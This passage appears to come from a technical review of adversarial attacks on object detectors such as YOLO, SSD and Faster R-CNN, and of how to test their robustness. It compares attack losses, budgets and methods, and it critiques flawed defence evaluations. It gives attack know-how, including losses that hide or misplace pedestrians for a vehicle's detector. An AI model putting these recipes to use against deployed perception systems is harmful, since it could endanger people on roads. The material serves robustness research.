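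The fabrication attack in *TOG* raises the full training loss, measured against the detector's own predictions on the clean image. In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, Chow and colleagues use almost the same formula for an "untargeted" attack and define fabrication in terms of objectness alone. A result for "TOG fabrication" is therefore evidence about a particular loss only if the formula is given with it.

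It is unclear why YOLOv3 fell almost to zero while YOLOv4 still had 24 points of mAP on KITTI under the objectness attack, but the direction of the attack is one likely reason. Choi and Tian raised the objectness loss, which has thousands of background terms, so much of the perturbation may have gone into creating false boxes while correct boxes survived. The vanishing attack instead pushes every score down. However, the fabrication attack also raises the loss, and it left YOLOv3 with only 1.4 points on VOC. The larger steps, the data and the network version may all have contributed.

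Chow and colleagues also trained one universal perturbation per detector on 12,800 images, again to make objects vanish. With the same budget, it lowered YOLOv3's mAP from 83.4 to 14.2 on VOC and from 54.9 to 12.7 on COCO. Training took 8 hours for the MobileNet version, but applying the perturbation to a new image took about a thousandth of a second. Chow and colleagues call this a black-box attack because applying the perturbation requires no access to the detector. But training requires the detector's gradients, and these scores were measured on the same detectors that supplied them.

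### An attack without an objectness term

AFOG can nearly disable YOLOv3 without an explicit objectness loss (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, ICCV 2025). The attack uses the sum of a box loss and a class loss, with a perturbation budget of about 8 levels and ten iterations.

AFOG multiplies the perturbation P by a map A that gives each pixel a weight:

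attacked image = Π(x + A · P)

Here x is the clean image and Π is the same projection as in PGD. The map starts at 1 everywhere and the perturbation starts as random noise. Each iteration updates both with gradients of the loss, so the attack can concentrate on the parts of the image where changes do the most damage.

The table compares AFOG with figures for TOG that Yahn and colleagues took from earlier work. All scores are mAP on VOC.

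| Detector | Clean | TOG | AFOG |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 83.4 | 0.56 | 2.28 |
| SSD300 | 76.1 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Faster R-CNN | 67.4 | 2.64 | 2.38 |

The text gives 2.62 instead of 2.28 for YOLOv3, but AFOG removes about 97% of the mAP either way. The TOG score of 0.56 matches none of the YOLOv3 results on VOC in the original *TOG* paper. It may come from the later untargeted attack, which uses all three losses. In that case, leaving out objectness raised the remaining mAP on YOLOv3 by at most about two points.

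The weight map probably explains little of AFOG's strength. In a test on transformer detectors, adding the map improved the attack by 15.1% on average. If an attack without the map left an mAP of 5, an improvement of that size would lower the mAP to about 4.2, so most of the damage would come from ordinary PGD on the two losses.

This seems to conflict with the YOLOv4 experiment, where neither the box loss nor the class loss did much damage alone. The two losses may do more damage together, but "box loss" may also mean different things in the two experiments. Yahn and colleagues write that their loss suppresses the confidence of the correct box, whereas CIoU uses only coordinates. Their formula compares the detector's outputs for each object before and after the attack and doesn't specify a GIoU or CIoU term. AFOG's results are therefore weak evidence that a loss using only coordinates is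 effective.

Its strength may also depend on image size, as Winter and colleagues found for DETR, but they did not report a resizing test for YOLOv3.

### IoU alone and IoU with scores

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (August 2025) tests overlap and scores together, but with patches. In a pilot experiment, a patch attack with a loss based only on IoU could lower the IoU to about 0.6, but the confidence stayed high enough for the detector to keep finding the person. The attack failed even when it had only one image to target.

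The final loss selects the ten predictions with the highest scores for a person and then minimises the largest value of

objectness × class score × IoU

where the IoU is measured against the largest person in the image. Suppose a box has a confidence of 0.90 and an IoU of 0.80, which gives a product of 0.72. Lowering the IoU to 0.60 reduces the product to 0.54, while lowering the confidence to 0.20 reduces it to 0.16 and removes the box at a threshold of 0.25. The attack gains from either change, but it gains most from weakening a prediction that is both confident and well placed.

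In the study's comparison of four losses, IoU alone again helped little, though that version used ten predictions chosen at random. Multiplying IoU by the class score or the objectness score worked better, and multiplying all three together worked best.

All four losses include IoU, so the comparison shows that adding scores strengthens an IoU loss, but it doesn't test whether adding IoU strengthens a score loss. The closest test of that is a comparison with T-SEA, an earlier patch attack that lowers only objectness. T-SEA patches trained on YOLOv3 reduced YOLOv5's average mAP on eight datasets to 59.8, and the new patches reduced it to 51.3. But the new method also pads some training images so that people take up less of the picture, which may account for part of the gain.

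This is indirect evidence about PGD, because patches have a different kind of budget and these patches had to work on networks that the attacker had not trained them on. The study also aimed to hide people completely. Its main measure counts an image as a success only if at least one person has no predicted box touching them, so merely shifting the boxes counts as a failure.

### YOLO networks without an objectness score

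YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLO26 have no separate objectness output. They use a box's highest class score as its confidence, so an attacker who wants to suppress an object has to lower its class scores.

This probably changes the ranking of the losses. In YOLOv4, the class loss covers only candidates assigned to an object. In YOLOv8, it covers all candidates and trains those on background to give every class a score near zero. It therefore takes over the role of YOLOv4's objectness loss, and attacking it should do far more damage than attacking YOLOv4's class loss did. The box loss does not take on this role, since it still covers only candidates assigned to an object.

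Results on SSD offer some support for this idea, since SSD has a background class instead of an objectness score. In the *TOG* experiments, the vanishing attack left the two SSD versions with an mAP of 5.6 and 9.9, while the two YOLOv3 networks fell to 0.3 and 0.6 on the same data. The mislabeling attack left both SSD versions at 0.8. AFOG was also slightly stronger than TOG on SSD300, though weaker on YOLOv3. An attack designed around objectness may lose its advantage when that score is missing, but SSD differs from modern YOLO networks in many other ways.

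In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024, published at the VISAPP conference in 2025), Phuc, Vuong and colleagues attacked YOLOv8 directly. Their attack raises the sum of the detector's losses, which they write as box, class and confidence losses, though on YOLOv8 the confidence loss can act only through the class scores. Unlike PGD with an L-infinity budget, the attack uses the size of each pixel's gradient as well as its sign, and it changes only pixels inside the predicted boxes.

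| YOLOv8 size | Clean mAP on COCO | mAP after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| n (smallest) | 25.0 | 0.06 |
| s | 33.3 | 0.03 |
| m | 37.0 | 0.02 |
| l | 38.9 | 0.02 |
| x (largest) | 40.0 | 0.05 |

All these scores use a confidence threshold of 0.50. In one example, after 90 iterations, the detector found nothing at that threshold but still returned inaccurate boxes at 0.25. The near-zero scores may therefore exaggerate the damage to a system with a lower threshold.

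The budget also differs from those in the other experiments. Phuc and colleagues measure distortion as 1 minus the normalised cross-correlation of the original and attacked images, which compares their patterns after subtracting each image's average brightness. Brightening every pixel by 20 levels would give a distortion of 0 if no pixel reached its maximum. Because this measure doesn't cap the change to each colour value, the results don't show how YOLOv8 would perform under a budget of 8 levels.

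Larger YOLO networks needed more distortion and more iterations. Phuc and colleagues found that the loss usually levelled off within 120 iterations, but an image of a person holding an orange, with one bounding box inside the other, took about 580. Perturbations made on YOLOv8x lowered YOLOv8n's mAP to 1.4, while those made on YOLOv8n lowered YOLOv8x's only to 29.5. Phuc and colleagues suggest that larger networks produce perturbations that generalise better. The perturbations for larger networks were also stronger, which could also explain this result.

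The attack combines its losses, so its results can't show whether the box loss contributed anything. The 2026 tests by Xu, Wang and Lu on YOLOv8s did not separate the effect of each loss either.

### What to expect from PGD with GIoU alone

None of these experiments used PGD with GIoU as the only loss, so the expectations below are inferences from related attacks.

The CIoU attack on YOLOv4 is the best guide to how much damage a GIoU attack would do, because the two losses are nearly equal for small sideways shifts of a box. With the same network, candidates, budget and ten steps, a GIoU attack would probably also lower AP50 by about 11 points on KITTI and 3 on COCO_traffic.

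A stricter accuracy score could make the same attack look much stronger. If an attack lowered the IoU of every box from 1 to 0.62 without changing labels or confidences, AP50 would stay at 100, but AP averaged over the ten COCO thresholds would fall to 30. Such a result seems plausible because IoU fell to about 0.6 in the patch pilot.

In experiments by Li, Xu and colleagues, PGD on the box outputs of 2,000 candidates nearly disabled Faster R-CNN, which is a reason not to dismiss box attacks. YOLOv4's box loss covers far fewer candidates, so a GIoU attack that includes several candidates per object could do better than the CIoU attack did, but the two detectors are too different to predict by how much.

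The evidence favours a loss that includes confidence when the attacker wants objects to disappear or AP50 to collapse. On YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, objectness is the obvious choice of confidence score. On YOLOv8 and later versions without objectness, class scores should replace it. Multiplying confidence by IoU is worth trying when the attacker also wants to remove badly placed boxes that still overlap the object.

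A GIoU loss alone makes more sense when the goal is to misplace a box that the detector still reports with high confidence. A vehicle that uses the box to estimate a pedestrian's position could then act on a wrong estimate with no sign that the detection had become uncertain. An attack on objectness would more likely remove the pedestrian from the output.

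## When does surviving these attacks show that a detector is robust?

A detector can survive an attack because it is robust or because the attack missed a perturbation that would have worked. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on robustness. If PGD lowers a detector's AP50 from 70 to 40, the worst perturbation within the budget leaves an AP50 of 40 or less. A stronger attack can lower this bound, but repeated failures to lower it further don't prove that the worst case has been found.

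A lower bound on accuracy under attack requires a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the output. Such proofs exist for some small classifiers. The developers of one network for handwritten digits proved that its accuracy under attack is at least 93.32%, and Croce and Hein's attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true figure lies between the two. For detectors, Li, Chen and Hu noted that provable methods worked only against very small perturbations. Claims that a detector is robust at a budget such as 8 levels are therefore based on failed attacks.

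According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench lists more than 120 defended classifiers. For each one, it gives the accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, and the best known estimate of its robust accuracy, which changes if someone finds a stronger attack.

### When gradients mislead the attack

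A model masks its gradients when damaging perturbations exist but the gradients are zero or point in directions that don't lead to them. PGD then fails, and the model looks robust.

This can happen without any change to the model's decisions. Suppose a two-class classifier scores "cat" 5 points higher than "dog", which gives "cat" a probability of 0.993. Multiplying both scores by 100 leaves the label unchanged but widens the gap to 500, and the probability of "dog" becomes so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. The gradient of cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is then exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

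Croce and Hein found this problem in a published defence by Atzmon and colleagues. The gradient was zero for almost every colour value, and dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make PGD work. They also designed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, called the difference of logits ratio (DLR). It divides the gap between the two highest scores by the gap between the highest and the third highest. For scores of 5, 3 and 1 the ratio is 0.5, and it stays 0.5 if all three scores are multiplied by 100.

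AutoAttack combines Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, Auto-PGD on the DLR loss, Square Attack with 5,000 queries, and FAB, a gradient attack that minimizes the perturbation needed to change the label. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Square Attack is included because it uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it.

The table shows five of the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Croce and Hein tested, each named after the first author of its defence. The figures are the percentage of images that each classifier still labelled correctly when the attack had a budget of about 8 levels.

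| Classifier | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Square Attack | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Atzmon | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| Pang | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| Xiao | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| Grathwohl (JEM-0) | 92.8 | 7.2 | 12.6 | 73.1 | 6.4 |

Attacking with the DLR loss breaks Pang's classifier completely, although it seems to be the most robust of the five when attacked with cross-entropy alone. Square Attack is stronger than both versions of Auto-PGD on Xiao's classifier but far weaker on Grathwohl's, where testing with it alone would have overestimated accuracy by 67 points.

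Croce and Hein tested 49 non-random defences. Under AutoAttack, all but one had a lower accuracy than originally published, and the difference was more than 10 points for 13 of them. Square Attack alone gave a lower accuracy than published for 17.

### How far this carries over to detectors

Some detector losses have the same weakness as cross-entropy. When an attack raises the objectness loss −log(C) on a real object, the gradient with respect to the network's raw score is proportional to 1 − C. This factor is 0.05 for an object with an objectness of 0.95 and 0.001 for one with 0.999, so the objects detected with the highest confidence contribute least to the attack's gradient.

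The GIoU loss has no such factor because it does not use confidence. But a defence can also block the gradient before the network computes the boxes, for example by rounding the input pixel values. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so PGD would fail with any loss.

Square Attack would still work against rounding, so it is a useful check on detectors too, but it is a less sensitive one because it seems to fall further behind gradient attacks as the task gets larger. On Mądry's classifier, which takes 32 × 32 pixel images, Square Attack left accuracy 9 points higher than the full suite did. On an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, which takes much larger images, the gap was 19 points. On YOLOv3, Square Attack left more than half of the mAP, while gradient attacks with a smaller budget left almost none. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of query and transfer attacks on defended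 classifiers, warns that Square Attack's performance can vary significantly between architectures and datasets.

If Square Attack does more damage to a YOLO network than PGD does with the same budget, something is probably wrong with the PGD attack. Square Attack normally does less damage, and that result does not rule out gradient masking.

The complete AutoAttack suite is harder to transfer to detectors. FAB looks for the nearest point at which the label changes, but a detector that returns ten boxes has no single such point. The suite is also slow to run, since 5,000 queries on each of the 4,952 images in the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set add up to about 25 million queries, or almost three days for a detector that processes 100 images per second.

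Keeping the most harmful attack result for each image is also less reliable for detectors than for classifiers. It gives a classifier's lowest accuracy because accuracy is an average over images, but AP50 is calculated by ranking the boxes from all images together. If the evaluator picks the perturbation that hides the most objects in each image, a different one that adds confident false boxes might have lowered AP50 further. The evaluator should therefore compute AP50 for each attack separately as well as for the combination, and report the lowest value.

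### A detector defence that failed a second test

*Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (Dong, Wei and Lin, 2022) introduced RobustDet, the defence that Li, Chen and Hu call AARD. RobustDet adds a network, the discriminator, that classifies each image as clean or attacked and mixes several sets of convolution filters accordingly, so clean and attacked images go through different versions of the detector.

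The detector was built on SSD and tested on PASCAL VOC with an attack budget of 8 levels. Under an attack on the classification loss, its AP50 was 41.5, compared with 1.8 for an ordinary SSD. Under three other attacks, its AP50 was between 42.4 and 52.0. On clean images, it was 75.4, only 2.1 points below the ordinary SSD.

RobustDet's advantage under attack disappeared when Li, Chen and Hu reduced the PGD step size from 8 levels to 2. The table gives AP50 on the VOC 2007 test set. The last column shows results under an attack on the class and box losses together, weighted to treat common and rare classes more evenly. MTD is Zhang and Wang's adversarial training method, and CWAT is a later version that balances the classes.

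| SSD version | Clean | Class attack | Box attack | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| RobustDet | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 20.3 |
| MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 | 19.6 |
| CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 20.4 |

RobustDet did slightly worse than an undefended detector under all three attacks. The adversarially trained detectors kept some of their accuracy, though MTD and CWAT had no clear advantage over ordinary adversarial training.

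Dong, Wei and Lin originally tested RobustDet against PGD with 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps, and the defence held up each time. But Li, Chen and Hu say that earlier evaluations used steps as large as the whole budget. If that was the case here and the attack started from the clean image, even 20 steps would never produce a change smaller than 8 levels, except where pixel values were clipped at 0 or 255. RobustDet's high clean accuracy could also have been a warning, since adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of the other SSD detectors by more than 20 points.

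Square Attack might not have exposed the problem either. Li, Chen and Hu found that the discriminator worked only on large perturbations, and Square Attack keeps nearly every colour value at the edge of the budget, so it would have produced the kind of image that the discriminator was good at recognising. Adding a second attack to an evaluation helps only if it can expose weaknesses that the first one misses.

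The re-evaluation included no YOLO networks. On VOC, Li, Chen and Hu tested SSD and Faster R-CNN. In further experiments on COCO, with a budget of 4 levels, they tested Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector. The error they found could happen with any detector, but their results don't show how a defended YOLO would score.

They got better results by starting from a backbone already adversarially trained on ImageNet, which raised Faster R-CNN's AP50 under the class attack from 19.0 to 32.2. On clean images, its AP50 was 69.7, compared with 80.4 for an undefended network. The scores under attack are upper bounds too, because they come from 20 steps of PGD without Square Attack.

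### Why a box loss alone is a weak test

The same study shows how attacking a defended detector only through GIoU could mislead an evaluator. On an undefended Faster R-CNN, the box attack was almost as strong as the class attack, leaving an AP50 of 0.2 on VOC compared with 0.1. After adversarial training, the two attacks gave very different results, as the table shows for detectors with adversarially trained backbones on COCO.

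| Detector | AP50 clean | AP50, class attack | AP50, box attack | AP75 clean | AP75, class attack | AP75, box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 49.3 | 25.5 | 40.5 | 31.6 | 15.1 | 17.0 |
| FCOS | 46.6 | 25.2 | 44.4 | 32.4 | 15.9 | 28.0 |
| DN-DETR | 49.1 | 27.7 | 43.8 | 33.4 | 17.1 | 25.0 |

The box attack lowered FCOS's AP50 by only 2.2 points, while the class attack lowered it by 21.4 points. An evaluator who used only the box loss would wrongly conclude that FCOS was almost immune at this budget.

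Part of the difference comes from the accuracy measure. At the stricter AP75, the box attack did nearly as much damage to Faster R-CNN as the class attack, because many boxes had moved too far to meet the IoU threshold of 0.75 but not the threshold of 0.5. On FCOS and DN-DETR, the class attack was still much stronger. A GIoU attack can therefore test how well a detector keeps its boxes in place, but surviving one doesn't mean the detector will keep finding the objects.

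### Defences that mislead query attacks

A badly tuned gradient attack made RobustDet look strong when it was weak. Square Attack can cause the same error when a defence changes the scores the model returns. Three defences published in 2026 change classifiers' scores without changing the predicted label.

Square Attack tries to lower the margin between the top two scores, and *Dashed Line Defense* changes that margin. It divides the range of margins into intervals and, within each one, switches between a rising and a falling curve. With the study's example settings, it maps three true margins to the following values.

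| True margin | Margin the attacker sees |
|---|---|
| 4.4 | 5.48 |
| 3.6 | 1.32 |
| 2.0 | 1.80 |

Suppose the attack has reached a true margin of 3.6 and a new square would lower it to 2.0. The attacker sees the margin rise from 1.32 to 1.80, so it discards the square. If the attack were at 2.0, it would accept a square that raised the true margin to 3.6.

*Random Logit Scaling* multiplies all the raw class scores by a new random number at each query. If the random factors for two queries are 0.5 and 1.5, a square that lowers the true margin from 2.0 to 1.8 seems to raise it from 1.0 to 2.7. The study reports that this scaling improved robustness to Square Attack by up to 80%.

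*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that changes the scores slightly so that the loss seems to fall in directions where it really rises. The change is fixed rather than random because an attacker can average out randomness over repeated queries.

Since the labels don't change, every image that fooled the model before the defence still fools it afterwards, and the model's worst-case accuracy stays the same. An attacker can find such an image with a transfer attack or with a query attack that uses only labels, and someone with the weights can run PGD on the model without the defence. Both *Dashed Line Defense* and *Random Logit Scaling* acknowledge that they do not stop label-only attacks. They aim to make query attacks harder, which is useful to a company that offers a model as an online service.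 But a failed Square Attack on such a service does not show that the model itself is robust.

Even the added difficulty may disappear once the attacker knows about the defence. An earlier defence, AAA-sine, changes the margin in a wave pattern so that it often falls when it should rise. *Dashed Line Defense* describes a simple attack in which the attacker lowers the visible margin until progress stops, then raises it until progress stops again, and keeps alternating. This reduced accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%. *Random Logit Scaling* proposes nearly the same attack and reports that it raised attack success rates by more than 35%.

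An attack on a random defence should average the loss over repeated queries. When Croce and Hein tested classifiers with random components, they had Square Attack keep a square only if it lowered the average loss over 20 queries. With 1,000 squares, this takes about 20,000 queries per image instead of 5,000.

These three studies did not test detectors, where changing the confidence scores would probably not stop a GIoU attack. The attack uses only the labels and coordinates of the final boxes, so it would be unaffected as long as the detector still returned the same boxes. To mislead it, the defender would have to falsify the coordinates, which harms honest users, especially when the objects are small.

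### Square Attack and PGD on the same YOLO

No published experiment appears to run both Square Attack and PGD on one YOLO network with a GIoU loss. Among the closest studies, Navaratnarajah and colleagues compared Square Attack with other query attacks on YOLOv11n, but did not use PGD or a GIoU loss. Nguyen and colleagues ran gradient attacks on YOLOv3, and the re-evaluation by Li, Chen and Hu used PGD with a box loss on other detectors, but neither study included Square Attack.

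Attack libraries might make the experiment easier. For example, Nguyen and colleagues took their version of DPatch from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source Python library. But a library can contain both attacks without anyone having used it to compare them.

Results from separate studies of Square Attack and PGD can't be compared directly, because the studies used different images, budgets and losses. The large difference in damage suggests that gradient attacks are stronger on undefended networks, but it doesn't show whether Square Attack succeeds on images where PGD fails, and that possibility is the main reason for using both.

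### What a sound test would include

Testers should first check that the attack works on an undefended copy of the detector. If it leaves an undefended YOLO with an AP50 of 25, a defended YOLO's score of 30 is very little evidence of robustness. Li, Chen and Hu used this kind of check when they could not obtain a defended model for panoptic segmentation, in which the network labels every pixel. The original study's attack lowered the undefended model's quality score to 12.3, while theirs lowered it to 1.5, so the published robustness was probably too high.

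The test should use several losses, which for a YOLO network should include GIoU alone, confidence alone and a combination of the two. Evaluators should run PGD with several step sizes, or use Auto-PGD instead, and use several random starts in either case. They should also run Square Attack with more than one random seed. They should report the detector's lowest score across all these runs, not the average.

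Showing that a detector is robust requires tests at several perturbation budgets and query limits. If Square Attack leaves an mAP of 40 after 1,000 queries, 34 after 2,000 and 29 after 4,000, the score is still falling, and 29 mostly reflects where the search stopped. The budgets should range from 0 to a value at which the attack must succeed. When each pixel value can change by 128 levels, an attacker can turn any image a uniform grey, which leaves nothing to detect, so if a detector still scores well at that budget, the attack is broken. A score that rises as the budget grows is another sign that the search is failing.

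Random noise of the same size as the attack's perturbation gives a baseline. If noise lowers AP50 from 70 to 66 and the attack lowers it to 63, the search accounts for only 3 of the 7 points lost. For Square Attack, random stripes and squares are a better baseline than separate random pixels, because they show how much damage the pattern does before the search selects any changes.

A transfer attack is a useful addition because it doesn't use the defended detector's gradients or scores. Li, Chen and Hu found that perturbations transferred more easily between detectors with the same backbone, so the source model should share the defended detector's backbone if possible. If a transfer attack does more damage than PGD run directly on the defended detector, PGD is not working properly.

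The attacker should also know the defence and adapt to it. This means computing gradients through a discriminator and trying small steps, averaging random outputs, or using a loss that ignores scores if the defence alters them. If the defence is adversarial training, the attacker has to recompute the perturbations on the retrained network, which Winter and colleagues may not have done for their YOLOv3. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* retrained its patches against YOLOv10 after each round of hardening.

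Finally, the developers should release the defended weights and code. Li, Chen and Hu were able to correct the figure of 41.5 for RobustDet because its developers had published both.
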